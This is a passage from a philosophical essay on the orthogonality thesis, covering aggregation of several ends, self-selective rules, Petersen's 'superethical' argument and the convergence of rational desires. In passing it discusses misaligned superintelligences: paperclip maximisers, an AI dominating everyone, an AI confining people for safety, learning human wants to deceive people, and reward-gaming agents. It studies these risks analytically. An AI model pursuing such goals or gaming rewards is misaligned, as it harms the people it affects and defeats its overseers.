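This doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because it assumes that an intelligent agent could have the ends in question, which an opponent of the thesis may deny. But a uniqueness theorem doesn't support that denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, one of Arrow's conditions was that an aggregation procedure must be able to handle any coherent individual preferences. Peitler and Schlag's proofs also depend on what the rule would do if the preferences were different. A rule that can handle any coherent ends gives us no reason to think that an intelligent agent couldn't have some of them.

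Armstrong pointed out that anyone who denies the thesis for a particular goal must believe, for example, that a human society with huge resources and a million years could not design an efficient agent with that goal, however much it wanted to. A proof that rational agents add up their ends on a zero-one scale gives no reason to expect this failure, since the designers could give the agent the goal as its only end. Armstrong also described a cruder design, in which a simple subsystem checks progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the rest of the AI if there is too little. The rest of the AI would need only to be intelligent and to care about surviving. Armstrong compared it to a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard at almost any task and is no less intelligent than before.

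### What reweighting cannot do

Now suppose instead that reason leaves the weights open. The agent at the buried site still can't end up with just any final goal. Imagine that its menu also includes a badly planned dig (e), with a utility of 0.5 for discovery and 0.4 for preservation. The larger partial dig (b) has 0.8 and 0.5. If the weight on discovery is w, the overall utility of b is higher than that of e by

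0.3w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.2w

This is positive for every w between 0 and 1, so no positive weights lead the agent to choose e. Measuring the ends in different units makes no difference, since that has the same effect as changing the weights. Nash's bargaining rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would not select e either, because they select only Pareto-optimal options.

In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross argue that, under uncertainty about values, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible preference. If we apply this to ends and treat every positive weighting as permissible, the agent may excavate the whole site (a), leave it sealed (d) or choose either of the original partial digs (b and c), but it may not choose e.

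If x ranks below y on every end, reweighting the ends can put x above y only by giving at least one of them a negative weight, which would mean wanting that end to fail. Because this limit concerns comparisons, whether it rules out an option depends on what else is available. If e and d were the only options, an agent with a weight above about 0.545 on discovery would choose e.

The limit still leaves much open where the ends disagree. Arrow made a similar point about economic policy in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. Abolishing an excise tax could make everyone better off if the government redistributed income suitably, but many redistributions would achieve this. We can conclude only that society should abolish the tax and adopt one of them. Arrow thought this was no prescription for action without a principle for choosing among them.

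But the limit also excludes most of the goals an agent could coherently have. Describing a coherent ranking of a thousand outcomes, and of the lotteries over them, takes 998 numbers, because two of the thousand utilities only set the zero and the unit. An agent with two fixed ends can vary only one number, the share of the weight on the first end. The agent at the site can't acquire the goal of counting sand grains by shifting a little weight from preservation to discovery.

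The limit disappears in an extreme case. Suppose an agent has a thousand ends, each of which favours a different outcome and is indifferent between all the rest. The weight on each end is then the overall utility of the outcome it favours, so the agent could have any goal, depending on the weights. Human ends often conflict, but unlike the ends in this example, nearly all of them count against some of the same outcomes, such as being hit by a bus.

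Even where the weights affect the outcome, the difference may be tolerable. In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong proposed a method for turning a person's contradictory preferences into one utility function. Armstrong accepted that there is "no principled trade-off between two preferences" and that the only general standard is Pareto optimality, but hoped that many different trade-offs would turn out acceptably, because the future could be vast and most preferences have diminishing returns. Suppose an agent divides some resources between two ends, and the utility of each end grows with the square root of what it gets. An end with a weight of only 0.2 would get about 6% of the resources and reach 24% of its maximum utility.

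Armstrong made an exception for directly opposed preferences, and discovery and preservation come close to that at a single site. One reader had a different worry, arguing that if total hedonic utilitarianism were the true moral theory, a method that gave it control of only a small fraction of the universe's resources would have a terrible outcome. So whether a range of trade-offs is acceptable depends partly on which values we use to judge it.

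### What "arbitrary" means

The argument from undetermined weights infers from open weights that the final goal is arbitrary, but "arbitrary" can mean that reason doesn't settle the goal, that the goal could have been just anything, or that nothing explains it. If reason leaves the weights open, the final goal is arbitrary only in the first sense. Option e shows that the goal could not have been just anything, at least for an agent with the two ends at the site. There may also be a good explanation of why the agent has its weights.

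No principle of reason requires English speakers to call a dog "dog". But the history of the language explains why they do, and a child learning English can't choose another word and expect to be understood. Similarly, the weights in an AI system might come from its designers' decisions or its training, and those in a person from temperament and upbringing. Someone who knew enough about these causes could predict the weights, even if no argument could show that they were the right ones.

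Bostrom wrote that the orthogonality thesis doesn't make goals unpredictable. If the designers of a superintelligent agent can give it the goal they intend, we can predict its goal by finding out what they want. If someone makes a digital copy of a human brain, the copy may inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after it becomes much more intelligent. Bostrom advised caution about predicting a copy's goals from the person's motives, because copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

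When philosophers talk about randomly generated goals, they needn't mean that the goals have no explanation. Tarsney uses a randomly generated utility function to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. The method of generating it isn't biased towards any outcome and doesn't rule out any utility function in advance. If we knew nothing about the agent at the site, we should think it just as likely to prefer e to b as b to e. Once we know its ends, we can be sure that it prefers b to e, even if we have no idea how it weighs those ends.

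There may also be something to know about comparisons that reason does not settle. In the discussion of *I'm an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined*, a reader suggested that moral realism might be compatible with indeterminacy, because ideal judges could all agree that there is no fact about how certain options rank. The author rejected this description, but the suggestion shows that someone can believe in objective moral truths and still think that reason leaves several weightings open.

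### Choosing a rule by a higher-order preference

Perhaps the agent could settle the weights itself. Many agents have preferences about their own preferences, called *higher-order preferences*. The agent at the site might want to be cautious, for example, and so give preservation more weight. Chang has suggested that people can resolve some hard choices by committing to one option, which gives them a reason they didn't have before.

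Such preferences can settle a choice without fixing an exact weight. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* describes a hypothetical AI that works out how someone should trade one preference against another, within limits set by the person's higher-order preferences. Suppose the agent at the site is willing to give up at least 0.6 but no more than 0.8 units of preservation for each unit of discovery. The weight on discovery must then be between 0.375 and about 0.444, and the smaller partial dig (c) is the best option throughout that range.

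But higher-order preferences can conflict as well. Suppose the agent wants to be inquisitive, which would mean a weight of 0.8 on discovery, but also wants to be a careful guardian, which would mean a weight of 0.2. If reason doesn't determine how to weigh discovery against preservation, it is hard to see how it could determine how to weigh inquisitiveness against care. If the two count equally, the weight on discovery is 0.5 and the agent chooses b, but if inquisitiveness has nine tenths of the influence, the weight is 0.74 and the agent digs up everything.

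The agent could appeal to a still higher level, which sometimes helps. Suppose it is undecided between two methods of combining a pair of numbers: taking the midpoint, or going a quarter of the way up from the lower number. Applied to 0.2 and 0.8, these give 0.5 and 0.35. The agent can then apply both methods to these results, which gives 0.425 and 0.3875. Each round reduces the gap to a quarter of its previous size, and the numbers close in on 0.4, so the agent should choose c. But if the second method went three quarters of the way up, the numbers would close in on 0.6 and the agent should choose b. If one method always took the lower number and the other always took the higher, the gap would never shrink. Appealing to higher levels can therefore give an agent a definite answer, but that answer depends on which methods the agent happened to take seriously at the start.

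Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that trying to avoid arbitrary design choices leads to a regress, and that existing proposals for where to stop are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement. Robinson offers a new strategy meant to improve on those proposals.

Armstrong's method stops the regress by starting with a default rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2019) summary of Armstrong's research agenda, the AI would do most of the work of inferring a person's preferences, but people would have to build in the process for combining them. By default, this process adds up some preferences in proportion to their intensity and combines others with a smoothed version of a rule that counts only the least satisfied preference. The choice of default matters at the site, where equal weights on the zero-one scale lead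 to b, but counting only the less satisfied end leads to c.

A person's higher-order preferences can then change the process, slightly if they are weak and completely if they are strong. Armstrong admits that the strength they need to make a serious difference is somewhat arbitrary. He compares the default process to a racing car that starts out with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor before an AI redesigns it. He also thinks people might reject any result the process gave them, because people are often contrarian.

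### Rules that choose themselves

An agent could also try to stop the regress by looking for a rule that selects itself when used to choose between rules. Koray (2000) introduced this test for societies in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*. A rule that fails the test seems inconsistent, because using it leads to the choice of a different rule.

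*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) gives an example with five voters. Three of them rank four options in the order x, y, z, w, and the other two rank them y, z, w, x. Plurality voting selects x, which has the most first places. The Borda rule gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on, and it selects y by 17 points to 14. The voters then use the Borda rule to choose between the two rules. The three who prefer x support plurality voting. With only two candidates, the Borda rule selects the one the majority prefers, so it selects plurality voting over itself. With different preferences, plurality voting selects the Borda rule over itself in the same way.

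Koray proved that, among rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorial rules, which always follow the same voter, always pass. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that the result holds even if a rule is tested against only one rival at a time. For an agent with several ends, a dictatorial rule would always follow the same end. But "always follow discovery" and "always follow preservation" both pass, so the test doesn't determine which end the agent follows.

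The ways around Koray's result don't help the agent at the site. If one option would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, majority rule passes the test, and it is the only rule that both passes and treats voters alike. But with just two conflicting ends, every vote is a tie. *Self-selective social choice functions* (2008) avoids the result with a constitution that excludes inefficient rules from the competition, but someone would first have to choose the constitution.

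These theorems cover rules that use only the order in which voters rank the options. Weighted sums also use the sizes of the gaps between options, and they pass the test too easily. Suppose the agent gives discovery a weight of 0.2 on a fixed scale and judges each rival rule by the option it leads to. The agent's own rule already picks the option with the highest weighted sum, so no rival can do better, and the agent keeps its rule and leaves the site sealed. An agent with a weight of 0.8 keeps its rule for the same reason and excavates everything. Häggström's paperclip maximiser likewise sees no reason to change its goal, because it judges every alternative by the number of paperclips.

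A rule that calculates new scales for each menu may fail to select itself. Suppose the agent has two discovery ends with identical utility functions, one for what the inhabitants ate and one for what they believed. On the full menu, the totals under menu-contingent utilitarianism are 2.1 for b and 2 for a, so it selects b. But if the agent uses it to choose between itself and a rule that selects a, the new scales make a worth 1 to each discovery end and b worth 1 to preservation, so it selects its rival by two to one. Self-selection is therefore a reason to prefer fixed scales, as menu independence was, but it doesn't favour any particular weights.

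### Possible goals and likely goals

Undetermined weights give some support to the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis, because agents with the same ends and the same intelligence could have different goals. But the support is narrow. At the site it covers goals that lie somewhere between discovery and preservation, and most of the goals in Bostrom's thesis have nothing to do with either. To get the full range of goals we need a wide range of *ends*, and if agents can have those, the thesis is true on this reading whether or not reason fixes the weights. (Writers on orthogonality don't seem to have drawn this conclusion, but it follows from the proof about unique rules.)

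The argument also doesn't apply to an agent with only one end. Bostrom's best-known examples are all of this kind. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi, for instance, has no other end to weigh against that one. A single end may still leave some trade-offs open, such as whether ten paperclips today are better than eleven next year, but the agent will be making paperclips however it settles them.

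Undetermined weights don't establish the independence reading, on which an agent's intelligence is no evidence of what it wants. Reason doesn't determine which side of the road people should drive on, but we can still confidently predict that a driver in France will keep to the right. If the training that made agents more capable also shifted their weights in the same direction, capable agents would tend to have similar goals even though no principle of rationality required it.

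A unique rule could count slightly against the independence reading. Suppose that less capable agents with the two ends at the site weigh them haphazardly and are equally likely to choose any of the original four options, while highly capable agents all follow relative utilitarianism. A highly capable agent with these ends would then be certain to choose b, while a less capable one would have only a 25% chance of choosing it. This difference would require intelligence to make agents follow the correct rule, which is doubtful if Parfit's hedonist can plan brilliantly and still be irrational about Tuesdays. We would also learn much less from an agent's capability if we didn't know its ends.

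Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligent systems that people might build. Under *incompleteness*, no such system could have certain goals. Under *convergence*, all such systems would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness alone would refute the thesis, but people who expect intelligent machines to turn out well usually have convergence in mind. A unique aggregation rule implies neither, because agents that combine their ends in the same way can still start with completely different ends.

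### Coherence and good goals

The argument from undetermined weights works better against the claim that coherence alone leads an agent to good goals. Part of that claim's appeal may come from its wording. Armstrong observes that it sounds plausible to say all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous to say all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task.

At the site, four coherent agents with the same two ends could do four different things. If only one of these is right, the other three agents have the wrong final goal, and making them more coherent won't correct it. An opponent could answer that rationality includes anonymity or some other requirement that picks out one set of weights, but this concedes that coherence isn't enough. Even then, an agent with bad ends could follow the correct rule perfectly and have a bad goal.

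If the weights are undetermined, an agent could also have only good ends and still combine them badly. An AI system that wants people to be both safe and free, but gives safety 99% of the weight, might coherently decide to keep everyone indoors under guard. Its good ends would offer some protection, since no positive weights could make it choose a world in which people were both less safe and less free than they could have been. But the balance between safety and freedom could still be very bad. Anyone who claims that coherence would prevent this would have to argue that trying to become coherent changes the ends themselves.

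## Whether coherence forces an agent to take in the ends of others

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an AI trying to make its goals coherent would probably end up taking account of everyone's goals. He is not the Sami Petersen who wrote about incomplete preferences. His conclusion would count against the orthogonality thesis. The proof that every coherent goal results from some set of ends would not defend the thesis if coherent agents can't have most of those ends, and a single rule for combining shared ends would lead them all to similar final goals.

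### From paperclips to everyone's goals

Petersen starts from Bostrom's concession that programmers can't write out a complicated goal in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts when it couldn't hold anything we would call paper. Nor does it settle whether an ordinary clip counts if nobody can ever use it because all the people and paper have become paperclips too. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

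It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal, though. If an AI changes its goal for a reason, the goal must have fallen short of some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and tries to escape it with *specificationism*, the view that some reasoning about what to do is a matter of making vague ends more precise. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, may always have wanted happiness and only later discovered that it meant good cheer rather than money. An agent makes such discoveries by judging how well all its beliefs and desires fit together. Petersen thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

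The rest of the argument extends coherence outwards from the agent:

1. A coherent agent's present goals must fit with its future ones, or it will work against itself.
2. A program can split or copy itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant. It should treat both as *successors* that carry on its goal.
3. The agent is itself a successor of its designers, who aimed it at something. To make its goal precise, it should find out what they had in mind. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.
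4. The designer might be a mad scientist taking revenge on a former boss at an office supply store. But the designer is a successor too, and there is no sharp line between the designer's goals and other people's. So the agent must look for coherence among everyone's goals.
5. Looking for coherence among everyone's goals is, plausibly, just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to program directly, such as making as many paperclips as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have so simple a goal, because the range of means available to an agent may help determine its goal. But if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) called the earlier paper "pretty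 cold" comfort, though the best he could offer.

If Bostrom's thesis is read as a claim about what is possible, the exception for simple goals matters more than the estimate. If a superintelligence can have a simple goal, it can have many of the goals Bostrom had in mind, such as calculating digits of pi, even if every step of Petersen's argument is sound.

### Acquiring a goal without reasoning about it

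An AI might also acquire a complicated goal without reasoning about what the goal should be. In reinforcement learning, a system can learn to get more reward without considering whether the reward is worth having. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that developers can train systems to be excellent at maximising almost any reward function, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points very skilfully by going round in circles indefinitely. If a reward function determines a system's final goal, as Dung tentatively suggests, then training can give the system a goal without the reasoning in Petersen's argument.

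Even an agent that does reason about a vague goal might not interpret it as its designers hoped. Petersen (2020) warns of *thinkful wishing*, in which we change what we want to suit the facts, as when we decide that the grapes we can't reach are probably sour. An agent unsure whether tiny clips count as paperclips could decide that they do because they are cheap to make, and its beliefs and goals would then fit together very well. Petersen also accepts that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because coherence has to satisfy some existing wants. To get an ethical result, designers would have to give the agent the right simple values at the start.

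### Goals that change on Tuesdays

To show that coherence extends over time, Petersen returns to Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom thought this person could still be a superb planner. Petersen thinks this is much less clear once we fill in the details, as the philosopher Sharon Street did with a character called Hortense.

To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday. But Parfit stipulated that on Tuesdays the hedonist cares about present pain in the normal way, so Hortense knows she will be horrified that day and cancel. To get the operation done, she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plot. Petersen concludes that she is changing her final goal twice a week. Bostrom himself holds that agents have good reason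 to avoid such changes, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still has it.

Hortense's difficulty comes from the change in her preferences at midnight. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), also thinks this change complicates the case. Street, who wanted to defend the rationality of such eccentrics, described another who avoids the difficulty. Because of a bizarre evolutionary history, this person goes through a psychological change every seven days, and on Tuesdays feels pain but doesn't mind it. This person has no reason to cancel the operation. Petersen agrees that such a person would be coherent, but explains this by saying that the person always wants to avoid distress, which pain doesn't cause on Tuesdays.

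The contrast suggests that coherence over time rules out goals that keep changing, but not goals that are merely odd. A paperclip maximiser has the same goal every day and, for the reason Häggström gave, will nearly always keep it.

### Successors and designers

Petersen next draws on attempts by Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit to extend our concern for our future selves to other people. The standard objection is that I later benefit from a sacrifice I make for my future self, but not from one I make for you. This objection is harder to apply to software, because if a program splits into two copies, there may be no fact about which is the original.

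But a blurred line can still separate very different things, as the line between red and yellow does. In Petersen's account, successors are united by a shared goal. Bostrom had suggested that we might tell future software agents apart by their values rather than their bodies or memories. A copy of a paperclip maximiser would then belong with the original, and so would a new machine that wanted paperclips, but a person who wanted to stay alive would not. This gives an agent a reason not to care who carries out its goal, but no reason to care about a different goal.

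Petersen answers that an agent still working out its goal can't yet know where these boundaries lie. That seems right, but uncertainty about the boundaries doesn't favour including everyone. The agent could settle its goal in a way that left most people outside them.

Looking back to the designers is Petersen's addition to Bostrom's account, and the case for it seems weaker than the case for looking ahead. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to make its successors want them too, because what they do will affect how many there are. It can't change what its predecessors wanted, and granting their wishes might produce fewer paperclips. People are in a similar position. As Petersen observes in the later article, evolution got people to reproduce by making them enjoy things like food and sex, but that doesn't make reproduction our one true final goal. And someone whose parents hoped they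 would take over the family shop can fully understand that hope and still not want to run a shop.

### Knowing what other people want

A superintelligent AI would find it useful to know what people want, if only to predict or deceive them. Whether this knowledge would change what the AI tried to achieve depends on the goal it already had. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. Finding out what is in the envelope settles what this AI should do, but only because its goal already refers to the envelope, and Bostrom accepts that learning changes only the AI's beliefs about its goal. An AI that wanted to make whatever its designers had in mind would likewise need to find out what that was, while an AI that just wanted objects of a certain shape would not.

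Dung makes a similar point about morality. Müller and Cannon thought that a generally intelligent agent should be able to reflect on its goals, and the philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to a situation's ethical features may be connected to learning to respond to its other features. Dung grants that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics, but it might still have no wish to act on its conclusions.

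Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order would connect the two, since it holds that a superintelligence would discover objective moral truths and act on them. The claim that it would act on them depends on *moral internalism*, which in a strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Both premises have considerable support among specialists in metaethics. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

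Dung replies that internalism is about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can admit that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice without caring about morality at all. They would say only that this professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. Internalism likewise allows for a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

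Bostrom's thesis is about skill at prediction and planning, and the machine in this example seems to have plenty of that. This is a reply to opponents who might object that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgements would lack some moral knowledge, and so wouldn't be superintelligent. Railton's suggestion is more of a threat to the independence reading. If AI systems could acquire very broad abilities only by being trained towards certain goals, highly capable systems would tend to have those goals. Dung regards this as an open question.

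### Reconciling everyone's goals

Suppose that an agent did set out to reconcile everyone's goals. It would then face the same problem as an agent with several ends of its own. Petersen illustrates the single-agent problem with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives. Petersen imagines scores for just three:

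| University | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Columbia wins 20 to 19 if we add the scores. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61, and with 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. Petersen asks how anyone should set the weights, and thinks it would be very sceptical to call the choice entirely arbitrary. We agonise over such decisions because we think one combination really would be better for us.

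That fairly describes how it feels, but people may also agonise because they can't predict how either job will turn out, or because they haven't decided what they want. Coherence reasoning also can't supply all the weights, because Petersen's own model of it needs some to begin with. He compares it to planning the tables at a wedding, where we score how well each pair of guests gets on and then look for the seating plan with the highest total. A computer can help with the search only after someone has chosen the scores.

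The table could also describe how well two policies satisfy three people. Anonymity is easier to defend for people than for ends, but it doesn't determine whether a score of 9 for one person means as much as a 9 for another, so the agent would still have to choose a common scale.

Petersen's argument also makes it harder to count agents, because it relies on agents not being sharply distinct from one another. Suppose one program wants discovery at the buried site and another wants preservation, and the second makes two copies of itself. If each copy counts, the weight on discovery falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and it is best to leave the site sealed. If the second program and its copies count as one, the agent weighing these ends needs to know when a copy that has started to change becomes a different agent.

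Two agents could therefore both try to reconcile everyone's goals and end up with different final goals. The difference might not be disastrous, because the limit on what reweighting can do applies here too, and a plan to turn the whole population into paperclips would have little chance of being adopted. Petersen's conclusion can hold even with some freedom in the weights, provided that the agent takes in everyone's goals.

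### Whether rational desires converge

Michael Smith once defended a bolder claim, that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, whatever they wanted at first. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making its desires more coherent and unified. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith didn't expect everyone to like the same drinks. A preference for beer over wine is part of a person's circumstances, and rational agents could all agree that someone with this preference has a reason to get beer. Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, which he thought was best explained by people discovering the same moral truths.

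Sobel objects that this treatment of beer works for tastes but not for ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach may be willing to eat it if they come to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Rational agents would therefore have to agree about which preferences were ideals and share those ideals. Some ideals have nothing to do with morality. For example, a person might want to keep dressing fashionably even if they stopped caring about fashion.

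Sobel also doubts the historical evidence. People have often reached moral agreement because they shared a religion or an upbringing, because they were wrong about the facts, or because those who disagreed could not object. And Smith needed convergence among all *possible* rational agents, however different their starting points. Agreement among human beings, who have much in common, is weak evidence for that.

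Agents could also converge in Smith's sense without taking in one another's ends. In Sobel's example, all rational agents want only their own pleasure. Nathan Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, imagines two parents whose children are drowning, with only one life preserver. Each parent wants to save their own child, so in one sense they want the same thing, but they can't both have it.

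Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, questions whether convergence among ideal agents would produce agreement about what actual people should do. Smith held that I have reason to do what my fully rational self would want me, as I am, to do. In Smith's example, someone has just lost a humiliating game of squash and badly wants to hit the winner with a racket. The loser's rational self would calmly shake hands, but would want the actual loser to leave the court. A loser with no violent urges should presumably shake hands. Perfectly rational advisers could therefore agree about everything and still give two people different advice because the two happen to want different things.

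Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, imagines one person who wants others to flourish and another who wants others to suffer and die, each for its own sake. He sees no reason why true beliefs and careful deliberation would make their values converge. Deliberation might even widen disagreements. Two people who disagree slightly about income tax could think hard about their principles and end up as a radical egalitarian and a supporter of laissez-faire.

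Hubin's *underdetermination thesis* bears most directly on the choice of an aggregation rule. It holds that at least one set of desires could lead to two different sets without any error of reasoning. A list of fruit that Hubin uses for another purpose shows how this might happen. Suppose I want to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. I could tidy up my desires by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, or by wanting everything on the list. Either way, I would change two of the five. Both results are simple and general, and coherence doesn't seem to favour either.

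If Hubin is right, two agents with the same desires could reason without error and still arrive at different ends, before weighing those ends against each other. The argument from undetermined weights takes an agent's ends as given, so Hubin's view would allow final goals to vary more than that argument suggests.

### Smith's appeal to the nature of agency

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls the earlier argument for convergence a failure. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who have each brought their beliefs and desires into balance and considered the other's arguments. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which reasoned badly, we would need to know which started from credible premises, and we can't decide that by assuming the moral conclusions that the convergence argument was meant to establish. In 1994 Smith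 tried to explain such disagreements by group-think or intellectual arrogance, but now admits to having had no independent way of identifying either.

Smith's new argument begins with what an agent is. A parasite can be better or worse as a parasite, depending on how well it gets food from its host. Smith thinks an agent can likewise be better or worse as an agent. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and does so *robustly*, meaning it would still succeed if circumstances were different.

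If an agent's reasons depend only on its own desires, once it has made them coherent, its success is fragile, because its later desires may lead it to undo what it is doing now and other agents may get in its way. Success would be more secure if all agents wanted everyone to have the ability to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. Smith concludes that ideal agents have these two desires and live among others who have them. Anyone without them is open to rational criticism, and should use self-control to act as if they had them.

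This convergence is far more limited than the one Smith defended in 1994. Apart from helping and not interfering, ideal agents may want very different things, and Smith no longer sees anything wrong with that. Although the argument is designed to show that rational agents share certain ends, it leaves the weights of these reasons "extremely vague". For example, it gives no definite answer about whether to interfere with one person in order to help five. Smith expects more philosophy to settle such questions only in part, and proposes that people settle the rest by agreeing on social rules.

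A paperclip maximiser might also accept that it falls short of Smith's ideal and not mind, unless being a better agent in Smith's sense led to more paperclips. Cooperation might lead to more paperclips if the agent needed other people. But Smith observes that an agent can instead protect its plans by being powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Smith considers this success fragile because it would disappear in nearby situations where the agent was weaker. For a superintelligence with an enormous advantage, those situations might not be very near, while the security of Smith's ideal agents depends on everyone else's self-control.

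Smith could still be right about what makes an agent ideal. The ideal includes knowledge and skill at choosing means, but the desires to help and not to interfere are further requirements. An agent that lacked both desires would be far from ideal, but it could still be better at prediction and planning than anyone else.

### A coherent Caligula

Some Kantian philosophers, most prominently Christine Korsgaard, think that seeking a consistent policy for acting is enough to make an agent ethical. As Petersen reports, Gibbard (1999) replied in *Morality as consistency in living* that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. This Caligula avoids Hortense's troubles because he wants the same thing every day. He could even be impartial and count his own suffering equally with everyone else's.

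Smith could say that Caligula is a bad agent because he constantly interferes with people, but this criticism doesn't identify any conflict among Caligula's beliefs and desires or any lack of skill. Hubin suggests that perhaps no actual person wants suffering purely for its own sake, or that those who do have other desires that could eventually lead them to change. That may well be true, but it would be a lucky fact about human nature that need not hold for an artificial agent.

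Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not rule out Caligula, so his argument adds beliefs about the lack of a sharp boundary between agents. But Caligula could hold those beliefs too, and he might conclude that it doesn't matter whose suffering he causes, as long as there is plenty of it. "Suffering" is also as hard to define as "happiness", so an AI with Caligula's goal would have to learn what the word covered, probably by studying what people most want to avoid. Learning more about people's goals would then help it make them suffer.
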